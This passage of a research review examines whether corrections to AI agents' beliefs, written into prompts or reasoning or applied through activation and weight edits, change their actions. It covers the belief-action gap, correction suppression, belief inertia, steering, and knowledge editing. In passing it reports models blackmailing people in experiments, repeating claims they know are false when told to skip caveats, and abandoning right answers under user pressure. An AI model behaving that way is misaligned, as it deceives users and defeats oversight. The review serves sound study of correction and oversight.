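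Jia and Mu varied the position of false claims and, like von Recum and colleagues, found that early ones did more harm. Errors inserted a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through led to wrong answers in 33.5, 27.4 and 22.5 percent of cases. The decline is small compared with the difference between their easiest and hardest datasets, and it has the same ambiguity, since a late error has fewer steps left to spread through.

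The most direct evidence on the timing of true information comes from Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They gave the model mathematics and programming problems with altered or incomplete instructions, then supplied the information it needed at points from 10 to 90 percent of the way through its reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the update came late.

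When updates came 30 percent of the way through the reasoning, roughly 80 percent of the resulting errors were cases where the model failed to check and use the new information. Wu and colleagues call this *self-doubt*. Adding short guidance to these updates on how to treat the new information eliminated the accuracy loss on two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on harder mathematics and programming. So on the easier problems, the updates had not come too late for the model to use them.

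However, these updates changed the problem, so the model's earlier reasoning may have been sound for the version it had read. When an overseer corrects a model's own mistake, the problem stays the same, and whatever led the model to the mistake is still in the prompt.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) comes closer to that case. Ni used multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered wrongly after a few sentences of reasoning, and added a note saying that another participant had given a particular answer, which was the correct one. When the prompt contained only the question and the note, the model answered correctly 80 percent of the time. When it also contained the model's earlier wrong reasoning and answer, the rate fell to 23 percent. Adding a true explanation to the note recovered much of the difference.

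The text of the earlier reasoning seems to block the correction, whoever wrote it. When Ni reversed the test, using correct earlier answers and wrong notes, the earlier reasoning protected the answer just as well when the prompt attributed it to someone else.

None of these experiments located the commitment point in a wrong chain of thought and then inserted the same true claim before and after it, so nobody has shown that commitment itself makes a late correction fail. Ni's figures suggest that when a mistake comes to light late, it may be worth deleting the wrong reasoning and having the model continue from the corrected claim, instead of adding the correction below the wrong reasoning.

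## Can an agent hold the right belief and still take the wrong action?

A correction can fix an action only if a false belief caused the mistake. Suppose the agent in the backup example already believes that the copy is incomplete and deletes the original anyway. Writing "The backup is not complete" into its reasoning would then give it no new information. Several recent studies try to tell such failures apart from those caused by false beliefs. They estimate what a model believes about its situation and compare that with what it does.

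### Measuring the gap

Whether an action fits a belief also depends on what the agent wants. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu and colleagues therefore estimate both. Let q(s) be the probability the agent gives to being in state s, and Q(s, a) the value it places on taking action a in that state. E stands for an average over the states, weighted by q. If the agent takes action a, the *belief-action gap* is

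R = max over a′ of E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

This is the value lost by taking a instead of the best action under the agent's own belief. A second quantity measures what the agent loses by not knowing the state:

I = E[max over a′ of Q(s, a′)] − max over a′ of E[Q(s, a′)]

The backup example has two states, two actions and invented values. The agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the backup is complete.

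| Action | Value if complete (30%) | Value if incomplete (70%) | Average under the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the original | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep the original | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent deletes the file, R is 6 − 3 = 3. An agent that could find out the state first would delete in one case and keep in the other, and would average 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. I is therefore 7.2 − 6 = 1.2, and the total shortfall, R + I, is 4.2.

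A second agent is 90 percent sure that the backup is complete. Deleting the file now has an average value of 9 and keeping it still has 6, so R is zero when the agent deletes. R is zero even if the backup is incomplete and the data is lost, because R measures whether the action fits the belief, which can be false. Correcting this agent's belief from 90 percent to 30 would help, because keeping the file would then be the better choice. The first agent was already at 30 percent. If someone convinced it that the backup was certainly incomplete and it still deleted the file, its R would grow from 3 to 6.

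### A grid with a key and a locked door

Okcu and colleagues measured R in gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole map as text and a note of whether it held the key. It then wrote its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The data cover 3,194 of these decisions.

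The researchers used probes to decode the model's beliefs about its position and the state of the key and door from its activations. They also estimated its beliefs by asking it questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. R uses the decoded beliefs but not the model's answers.

They estimated values by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers preferences from choices. In this method, the probability that the model chooses an action is proportional to e^g, where g is the value of the state the action leads to, and the values are fitted to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The researchers did this twice, once for actions the model had to choose straight from the map and once for actions it chose after reasoning.

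| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell by about 43 percent, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. In states new to the probes, their top prediction of the model's position was within one cell of the truth 95.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 percent after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions more consistent with the beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

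But R could also have fallen for two less interesting reasons. First, the values are derived from the same actions that R is computed on, and they explained the actions after reasoning better. On new states, they predicted 45.2 percent of the model's moves after reasoning but only 29.2 percent before it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25 percent. Values that explain the choices better make R smaller almost by construction. Second, a vaguer belief averages over more positions, which tends to bring the four moves' average values closer together, so R shrinks and I grows. In states new to the probes, the total shortfall barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.670.

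The model's own reports don't depend on the fitted values. At many points in the model's reasoning, Okcu and colleagues used forced early answering to find its preferred move, and asked it six questions about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases (2.1 percent). The preference changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

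So false beliefs about the immediate surroundings rarely explain why the model changed its choice. But a route depends mostly on things beyond those surroundings. An agent that miscounts the steps to the key or mistakes a dead end for a passage has a false belief that none of the six questions would reveal.

The clearest examples are three decisions in which the model chose to move into a wall, although when the researchers asked in a separate run, it correctly reported that the cell was blocked. The model may not have believed this when it chose its move, because the question may have prompted it to work out whether the cell was blocked.

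### A sentence that names the move

Okcu and colleagues also tested what could change the model's choice. They cut off its reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence ending in "the correct move here is", followed by the move the model ranked second at that point. They then added a fixed phrase to make the model choose immediately. The results below cover the 201 cases in which the named move differed from the model's choice in the original run.

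| Probability of the original choice at the cut | Cases in which the model switched to the named move (%) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0 |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5 |

A neutral sentence of similar form, which named no move, changed the choice in 9.6 percent of cases. Most of the effect therefore comes from the sentence's content rather than from adding a sentence at all.

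Editing the activations had far less effect. When the researchers added a direction associated with a target move at the last dozen tokens of the reasoning, the model chose that move in 3.6 percent of cases, exactly as often as with a random direction of the same size. They had picked this location because a probe could measure how decided the model was from the activations there, but editing those activations need not change which move the model prefers. Overwriting all of them with activations from a different decision worked better, but still only in 20.8 percent of cases.

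The table doesn't prove that correcting an agent's beliefs changes its actions, because the added sentence recommended a move and made no claim about the grid, such as that the way up was blocked or that the key lay to the left. The equivalent in the backup example would be "the correct command here is to keep the file". An agent can obey that sentence without working out what an incomplete backup implies, so the table doesn't test the step in doubt, which is the one from belief to action.

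The recommendation was also not necessarily good. The model's preferred move was optimal at about 77 percent of the points the researchers checked, so the second-ranked move will often have been worse. The experiment shows that the model's choice follows its written reasoning when that reasoning ends in a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right.

### Playing badly against a well-understood opponent

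Sobotka and colleagues use games whose payoffs are stated in the prompt, so they don't have to guess the model's values. In the simplest game, a model plays repeated rounds against an opponent who chooses A or B with fixed probabilities. The prompt also includes the history of play, and the model must reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. A probe decodes the model's belief about how likely the opponent is to play each action. The researchers then work out the *best response*, the action with the highest average payoff under that belief, and compare it with the model's own play.

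For all three open models tested, the best response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because the comparison uses the probabilities the model gives to the letters for both actions. A game in which the model puts 0.99 on the better action still falls slightly short and counts towards the 95 percent.

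On a scale where random play scores 0 and play with full knowledge of the opponent's strategy scores 100, Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.4. Playing the best responses to the beliefs decoded from its activations would have closed 96.2 percent of the gap to 100, for a score of about 97.5. The activations therefore contained the information needed to play well, and a weighted sum of them was enough to recover it.

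Failing to use a belief about the opponent doesn't explain all of the loss. In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, B earns more than A whatever the opponent does: 9.6 points rather than 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 rather than 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A player can therefore choose correctly without any belief about the opponent. Since the researchers drew the payoffs at random, about half of all the games should be like this.

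One cause of the bad play is Llama's bias towards the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, B's probability was lower and varied widely. The bias towards A remained when the researchers listed B first. Making the model's belief about the opponent more accurate wouldn't remove this bias.

The researchers wrote the model's decoded belief into the prompt. This is closer to a correction than Okcu and colleagues' sentence because it describes the opponent and leaves the choice to the model. It changed the model's play considerably and partly reduced the letter bias. By comparison, steering the activations towards a belief moved play in the intended direction in about 70 percent of the repeated games, compared with 50 percent by chance, and in poker the steering results for gpt-oss-20b stayed near chance.

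The written beliefs did not reliably raise payoffs. In the repeated games, the decoded beliefs were almost as useful as the truth, so inaccurate information can't be the main reason. The models responded to the beliefs but did not consistently infer what those beliefs implied.

Newer models do better in the simplest games. In only 8.5 percent of two-action games could GPT-5.4 mini have raised its payoff by best responding to its own stated beliefs, but the figure was 28.1 percent in games with three actions. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed little of the letter bias. Sobotka and colleagues noticed that Claude writes out its beliefs about the opponent before choosing, which may partly explain this.

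An agent can also take the right action without holding the right belief. In one version of the game, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. Probes were worst at decoding the opponent's type in this version, yet Llama chose the best response 94 percent of the time. It could probably choose well from the payoffs and the history without identifying the opponent's type.

### Models that know a claim is false and repeat it

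In everyday use, an instruction is more likely than a favourite letter to stop a model from acting on what it believes. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each rest on a false claim. One asks for the main features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008. Given only this request, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. When the same request came from someone who was writing a literature review and wanted formal prose in LaTeX covering only what they had outlined, the model described a debut in 2008.

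Chen and colleagues call this *correction suppression*. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the 300 claims when they stood alone, but went along with 259 of those 289 (90 percent) when they came with a task. Across the eight models, the rate ranged from 19 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90 percent for GPT-5.1.

These are close to worst-case figures. The researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim and counted the correction as suppressed if any version led the model to treat the claim as fact. In a separate test with one combined set of task instructions, GPT-5.1 treated 30 percent of the claims as fact.

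Requests to leave things out, such as "no disclaimers needed", had the largest effect of any single part of the prompt. GPT-5.1 complied 90 percent of the time when told to state the claim as fact and add no caveats. Compliance fell to 38 percent when more extreme wording told it to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise, perhaps because that wording resembled the manipulation that models learn to refuse.

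To some extent, the models did as they were told. Under the formula for R, an agent that values obeying the request above being accurate has no belief-action gap when it repeats the false date, because its action fits both its belief and its priorities. One would want to change the priorities. Supplying the true date might still help by making the error harder to ignore, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

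They argue from Qwen3.5-9B's activations that the model still registers the error during the task. Its activations at the false claim were nearly identical with and without the surrounding instructions, and the claims it found most surprising in one setting were also the most surprising in the other (a correlation of 0.96). This is weak evidence, because the same words would produce similar activations and surprise even if the model never recognised them as false. It is more persuasive that the model corrects the same claims when they stand alone, but this shows only that it can retrieve the truth, not that it does so during a task.

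Adding an instruction to check facts restored 20.5 percent of this model's suppressed corrections. Steering the activations towards correction restored 58.2 percent, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, fell from 77.6 to 61.0 percent.

### When the belief itself is out of date

Sometimes an agent takes the wrong action because its belief is wrong, even when the correct information is in front of it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do household chores in text simulations. In one example, the agent looks at a table with a knife on it, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and searches elsewhere.

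The researchers collected 100 such cases from small models trained for these tasks. At three moments they asked a yes/no question about the overlooked fact and compared the model's scores for the two answers. They subtracted the difference the model shows with no history, in case the question itself invites a "yes". Before its last action, the model favored neither answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, it formed a strong and wrong expectation. Seeing the result weakened that expectation only a little, and on average the answer stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. The same failure appeared in 95 percent of the cases when only the last two turns were left in the prompt, so a long history was not the cause.

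They then added a description of the true state of the environment to the history. With it, the models answered correctly and completed more of the tasks. This is a full correction, unlike the sentence in the grid world, because it describes the situation and leaves the agent to decide what to do. It is the best evidence among these studies that correcting a belief can repair an action. A neutral control would have made the evidence stronger, since the description may include useful facts besides the one the agent had missed.

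An overseer usually doesn't know the true state, so Wang and colleagues also had agents correct their own beliefs. Before each action, the agent writes what it expected to see, compares this with what it saw, and states its updated belief. Prompting DeepSeek V3.2 to write these steps raised its success rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points across three simulations. Training small models to write them raised their success rates by 10.4 points.

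Extra writing alone might account for some of that. In one comparison, an agent that reflected several times succeeded in 46.3 percent of tasks. The agent that wrote out its expectations and beliefs succeeded in 49.8 percent and used slightly fewer tokens. The difference favors writing out expectations and beliefs, but it amounts to only about five of the 134 test tasks.

The household agents gave the wrong answer when asked about the knife, but the grid-world agent gave the right answer about the wall and still walked into it. Asking an agent about the relevant fact before correcting its belief is therefore an easy first check. If the agent already answers correctly, something other than its stated belief is probably causing the wrong action.

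### Why one sentence did so much in the grid world

In the grid world, a single handwritten sentence redirected gpt-oss-20b in most cases, but handwritten sentences in the blackmail experiments hardly changed how often models blackmailed someone. The most obvious difference is that the grid-world model had to choose a move immediately, with no chance to question the sentence. The models in the blackmail scenario went on reasoning, often at length, and could return to their earlier plan.

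The blackmail results support this explanation. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences written by another model, the plan changed in the text right after the insertion 64 percent of the time, but the final blackmail rate barely changed. If the models had been forced to act right then, the inserted sentences might have seemed to have a much larger effect.

On the other hand, the switches in the grid world might not have lasted. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned without interference, it changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. Even when it gave its eventual choice a probability above 0.9, its preference had a 9 percent chance of changing again. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, models usually followed an inserted conclusion less often if they could explain themselves first, which also suggests that the switches might not have lasted.

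Time to reason cannot be the whole explanation, because sentences that the models could plausibly have written themselves sharply reduced blackmail even though the reasoning continued. The content of the sentence also matters. "The correct move here is" followed by a direction settles a choice among four options, and it names one that the model already ranked second. If a question only asks the model to reconsider, the model has to find an alternative itself, and that alternative may be just as bad.

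The household agents wrote out a thought before they acted, which shows that a factual correction can still have an effect after some further reasoning. But the true description appeared in the history, alongside messages from the environment, and text there may influence a model more than a sentence placed in its own reasoning.

The grid world would suit an experiment to separate these influences, because the best moves are known. The experiment could start from decisions where the model is heading for a worse move and insert either a recommendation ("the correct move is up") or a true fact that implies it ("the corridor to the right is a dead end"). The model would then either choose immediately or finish its reasoning first. If the fact improved the choice only when the model had time to reason, the difficulty would lie in working out which move the fact implies. If both sentences improved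 immediate choices but not those made after further reasoning, the model would be returning to its earlier course.

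## Can a wrong action be fixed by editing the model's internal representations?

The game-playing models that Sobotka and colleagues studied often played badly even though their activations contained the information they needed to play well. Strengthening correct information that a model already contains might work better than writing a correction into the text. Attempts to do this barely changed moves in the grid world and had at most a moderate effect in the strategic games. Other researchers have tried this approach on factual mistakes, missed medical emergencies and wrong exam answers.

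### From a probe to a steering vector

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, every layer reads this list and adds its results to it, so anything an experimenter adds at one layer can reach all later layers.

The vector to add can be a difference between two averages, like the one Cox and colleagues used. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, gave models trivia and science questions followed by right or wrong answers, and recorded the activations at the last token of each answer. Their *steering vector* is

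v = (mean activation after right answers) − (mean activation after wrong answers)

To make a model treat a new answer as wrong, they change its activation h at the end of that answer to

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose, with invented numbers and a list of only two, that right answers average (3, 1) and wrong ones (1, 1). Then v is (2, 0), and subtracting 1.2v turns an activation of (2.5, 4) into (0.1, 4). The first number now resembles that of a wrong answer, while the second, which has nothing to do with correctness, stays the same.

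Yang and Jia tested this on requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about the person separately, then let the model continue from each answer. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26 percent of its wrong answers without steering and 93 percent with it. But only 52 percent of its retractions were justified with steering, down from 90 percent without it. About half of the test answers were right, so the steered model must have retracted nearly nine in ten of those too.

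*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026) proposes an explanation that fits this result. It treats steering as a change in the model's prior, meaning how strongly the model favours a concept before it takes the prompt into account. In the usual form of Bayes' rule,

log odds = log prior odds + evidence from the prompt

and steering adds a constant to the first term. Suppose the log odds that an answer is wrong are −1 for a wrong answer and −2 for a right one, and that the model retracts whenever they are above zero. Adding 3 gives 2 and 1, so the model retracts both. It is no better at telling them apart, because the same push applies to every case. Real models are messier than this, but a fixed vector can often do no more than move a threshold.

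Steering can work better when someone knows where the mistake is. Yang and Jia found school arithmetic problems in which Llama had made an intermediate error, and steered only at the token where the error occurred. The model then reached the right final answer in 20 percent of these cases. The edit prompted the model to reconsider, but the model still had to work out the right number.

### Readable information may go unused

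A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose two numbers in the activations, p and q, both rise when a message describes an emergency, but later layers use only p to choose the reply. If q is less noisy, a probe will rely on q and detect emergencies almost perfectly, yet raising q will not change the reply. Raising p will change it, but may also make the diagnosis less accurate if later layers use p to work that out.

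Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) measured a split of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They separated the vector for each concept into two parts, one made of directions that tend to make the model say particular words later, and the other containing the rest. The first part held only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, but when they used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. An equally large swap using the second part succeeded in 5 percent.

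The researchers chose the small part of the vector for its effect on words, so its better performance on this task is expected. It is more surprising that the other 93 percent had so little effect. A probe could learn to recognise a concept from that larger part, and steering along the direction it learned would hardly change the model's report.

### Missed emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four kinds of internal edit using 400 patient messages and notes. Doctors judged that 144 of these described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The model had to recommend an action, such as calling an ambulance, or reassure the patient. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent), and Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named concepts, flagged 51 (35 percent).

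A probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent, which is the chance that it ranks a random hazard above a random benign case. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45 percent detection rate from this figure and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. This difference has no clear meaning because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the detection rate is measured at one threshold.

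The probe may also have had an easier task than recognising hazards. One doctor wrote half the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from US Medicaid patients. The doctor's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a classifier that only recognised which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 83 percent. The probe also scored 96 percent at the first layer, where activations encode little beyond individual words. Some of what Basu and colleagues call the model's knowledge may therefore be vocabulary and writing style that the probe learned from the doctors' labels to associate with hazards.

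The table shows the main edits. "Strength" is the multiplier α.

| Model and edit | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features of a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
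| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling results cover only the half of the cases that the doctor wrote. The headline result comes from switching hazard concepts off, which is odd because a correction would switch them on. Raising them to the high levels seen in correctly flagged cases had about the same effect, fixing 19 misses but losing 24 correct detections. Basu and colleagues point out that nearly all concept values were close to zero and hardly differed between flagged and missed hazards, so the layer probably contributed little to the replies.

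Chance could explain most of the changes in Steerling's replies. The model chose its words partly at random, at least in the unedited run, where it flagged 47 of these 132 hazards, or 36 percent. If a second run flagged 36 percent regardless of which ones the first run flagged, it would fix 36 percent of the misses and break 64 percent of the detections. Editing random concepts fixed 31 percent and broke 62 percent. A second run without edits would have shown how much change to expect from chance alone.

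A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which should be active at once. Basu and colleagues trained one on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases, and found 3,695 features linked to hazards. They set the top 20 to their average level in correctly flagged cases, and then to twice that level. Neither edit changed any result. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The edit may also have been too small, because about 1,455 features were active on a typical token, or the features may have been poor. Using the same code to produce a known effect would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

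The last edit adds a vector that points from the average missed hazard to the average flagged one. At strength 10, it fixed almost five times as many cases as it broke. The effect is probably real, since at strength 5 the vector fixed 10 more cases than it broke, while a random vector broke 6 more than it fixed. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time to test a random vector at strength 10. However, they computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which may exaggerate its benefit, and they don't report its effect on the 256 benign cases. A vector that pushes every case towards an alarm, just as Yang and Jia's vector produced more retractions, would fix misses and break few detections, but it would also cause false alarms in the benign cases.

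The scoring adds further doubt. A reply counted as a detection only if it contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". The prompt suggested "contact doctor" as a recommendation, but the list doesn't include that phrase. A refined scoring rule raised Qwen's detection rate from 45 to 73 percent, which removes about half of the 79 misses. Basu and colleagues argue that the original rule treats edited and unedited replies alike. It does, but in a "fixed" case the model may have already given good advice, and the edit may have only changed the wording.

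Basu and colleagues conclude that the gap may be a fundamental limit of this kind of steering. That claim is too broad for a study of two small models on one task with a very small autoencoder. Their results do seem to support the narrower finding that a nearly perfect probe did not lead to an edit that fixed most of the errors.

### When an error direction overlaps with the reasoning

A larger study, Liu's *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), used multiple-choice questions from medical exams, which are easy to score. Liu selected questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, then studied the failed attempts. These failures, which Liu calls *overthinking*, seem like good candidates for steering because the model can usually solve the problem.

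A probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing "other". Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed steering on 1,273 test questions, varying the vector, the layer, the strength and the number of directions. None reliably improved the model's accuracy. With a vector aimed at the type of failure, for example, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 2.6 points.

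The edits were strong enough to affect the model's answers. When Liu reran three versions to examine the text, between 38 and 56 percent of the answers changed. For two kinds of steering, the changes ruined at least twice as many answers as they fixed. Liu also used the same code to steer the model towards refusing requests, and that worked.

Liu's explanation is that the error signal is entangled with the computation that solves the problem. About 88 percent of the average error vector lay along a general direction separating right reasoning from wrong. Steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, even though it pointed towards right answers. Liu also removed the overthinking direction, d, from the activations altogether:

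h′ = h − (h · d)d

where d has length 1. This fixed 131 answers and ruined 177, a loss of 3.6 points, while removing random directions made no difference on average. The direction therefore does matter to the model. Liu adds that the results fit two accounts equally well. The error signal may share its direction with useful computation, or correct reasoning may itself depend on that direction.

Timing probably also contributes. The probe was accurate at the end of a finished response, but at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, it was right only 54.4 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. So the signal mostly appears while the model is making the mistake. A vector taken from finished responses may capture the features of a failed solution but nothing that would have prevented the failure.

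An edit that adapts to each case did slightly better. Liu trained a small network to change the activations based on their values. It fixed 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. This modest gain suggests that the useful and harmful parts of the signal are at least partly separable.

The activations were more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. Liu trained another probe to estimate whether a finished answer was right. Its AUROC on new questions was only 0.61, but that beat five standard measures of uncertainty. Keeping only the 60 percent of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3 percent, though the remaining questions then need another source of answers. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 72.7 percent on all the questions but took ten times as much computation.

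### Edits that do change the decision

Other edits had clearer effects. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested two models, with 27 billion and 70 billion weights, on questions that came with a false claim. For example, they told the models that George Auriol worked in London, then asked where he worked (the true answer is Paris). The models reason before answering, and the researchers treat the representations of Paris and London as competing beliefs.

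To find these beliefs, they copy an activation into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check whether the model then describes Paris or London. The *dominance* of a belief is the share of layers and positions in the reasoning from which it can be recovered this way. In Gemma 3 27B, the true answer's dominance was typically 0.45 higher than the false answer's when there was no false claim, but typically 0.35 lower when there was one.

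Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tried to strengthen the belief the model had not chosen. They took an activation h* that encoded only that belief and added it at regular intervals during the reasoning:

h′ = (h + αh*) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αh*‖

The fraction keeps the size of the activation the same. To measure the effect, they used the margin between the scores the model gave the true and false answers just before it answered. On the factual questions, the margin moved in the intended direction in these shares of cases:

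| Belief strengthened | Gemma 3 27B (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer (a correction) | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| The false answer (a corruption) | 85.4 | 75.5 |

An edit with no systematic effect should score about 50 percent, so the beliefs do seem to influence the decision. Corruptions worked better in Gemma and corrections in Llama, so the results don't support a general rule about which works better. But an edit counts as a success here even if the margin barely moves and the model still gives the same answer, so the figures don't measure how many wrong answers became right.

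Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, also report that steering along probe directions reliably changes behaviour. The clearest results came from individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Mendozza and Søgaard take this as evidence that large models meet the "use" condition for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. But as part of that condition, Herrmann and Levinstein also expect a model to get better at its tasks when its beliefs go from false to true. A change in behaviour alone doesn't show that improvement, and the medical studies found little of it.

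Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, come closest to fixing a wrong action by editing a model's internal representations. They studied models that give up a right answer when a user insists on a wrong one. In their main test, the model infers a hidden fact from clues with stated odds, and then the user disagrees. If the prompt says that the user is reliable, the disagreement is evidence that the model should take into account. Otherwise it is only pressure, and the model should keep its answer. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its answer under pressure 77 percent of the time.

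Yang and Yeung first looked for the place in the model that controls the answer. Replacing the activation at the moment of decision with one from a run that had reached the opposite answer flipped the answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the replacement came from a run with the same answer. The effect appeared abruptly at layer 24 of 28, and 16 directions accounted for most of it. Other directions, nearly perpendicular to these, controlled whether the model added a caveat. They also found directions for stated confidence, but editing those hardly changed the confidence the model reported.

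Their repair uses two runs. The model first processes the prompt with the pressure removed but any real evidence kept. Then, in the run with pressure, they move the activations in the last few layers towards those of the first run:

h′ = h + P(h_ref − h)

Here h_ref is the activation from the run without pressure, and P restricts the change to the chosen directions. In the full version, P includes every direction. With this version, the model kept the right answer under pressure and followed real evidence in essentially every case. With the best fixed vector, it did so in only 53 and 57 percent of cases, respectively.

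Another test used questions that the model had answered wrongly. The prompt included a reliable correction, while the user pushed a different wrong answer. Three models followed the correction 57 to 73 percent of the time without the edit and 68 to 87 percent with it. The edit helped the models correct their errors despite the user, but the true answer came from the prompt.

The method also requires someone to separate the pressure from the evidence in the prompt. Anyone who can do that already has the answer from the first run and could use it. Yang and Yeung therefore present the two-run version as a demonstration of what controls the report. A one-run version resisted pressure in 73 percent of cases and followed evidence in 97 percent.

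### Why some edits succeed

The results look less contradictory once one compares what each study counted as success:

| Study | Source of the edit | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Jia | Fixed vector | Model retracts its answer | 93% of wrong answers, and most right ones |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Activation from the same case | Scores shift towards the intended answer | 67–85% of cases |
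| Yang and Yeung | Matched run without pressure | Model keeps its answer under pressure | Nearly 100% |
| Basu and colleagues | Fixed vector, strength 10 | Missed hazard flagged | 24% fixed, 6% of detections broken |
| Liu | Fixed vectors | Exam accuracy | No reliable gain |

Making a model behave differently is much easier than making it behave correctly. Steering would have looked powerful in Liu's study if Liu had counted changed answers. Yang and Jia's steering would have looked like a near-complete solution if they had counted only retractions of wrong answers.

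Whether an edit works also depends on the task. Refusing, retracting and giving in to a user are all choices between two responses, and a single direction can favour one of them. Mistakes in a medical exam have less in common. One question may call for a different drug and the next for a different diagnosis, so no single vector contains the missing step for both. Liu's measurements are consistent with this. Of the two directions compared, only the refusal direction worked, and it had almost no overlap with the general direction between right and wrong reasoning. A comparison of two directions can't establish a rule, however.

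The most successful edits also used information about the particular case. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues knew which answer to strengthen, and Yang and Yeung had a second run to copy from. A fixed vector contains no such information, so it can only help if the model has already computed the right answer and something general, such as a tendency not to raise alarms, stops it from acting on that answer.

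Researchers could test whether editing activations offers anything beyond editing text by trying both on cases the model gets wrong. In one run, they would add a true claim to the model's reasoning as a sentence. In another, they would instead insert an activation copied from a run that contained that sentence. They could then compare how many errors each method fixes and how many right answers it ruins on other cases.

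## Does changing a fact in the model's weights change what it does?

An edit to the weights applies to every later conversation, so we can't use one to tell the agent in the backup example that today's copy stopped early. We could use one to teach the agent that this backup program sometimes prints a success message after a failed copy. An agent that uses this fact will check the copy before it deletes anything, while one that has only learned to repeat it will describe the flaw correctly when asked and delete the original anyway.

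Researchers use the term *knowledge editing* for changing a fact in a model by changing its weights directly, training it further, or putting the new fact in the prompt.

### Rewriting one association

Editing methods usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Leonardo DiCaprio, citizen of, United States). An edit replaces the object, for example changing "United States" to "Syria".

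ROME and MEMIT, two well-known methods from 2022 and 2023, change matrices in the middle of the model. One can think of such a matrix, W, as a memory. A list of numbers k that represents the subject goes in, and a list v of associated information comes out. ROME first finds a list v* that would make the model answer "Syria", then changes the matrix so that k returns v*. In its simplest form, the update is

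W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*, as intended. For any other input x, the output shifts by

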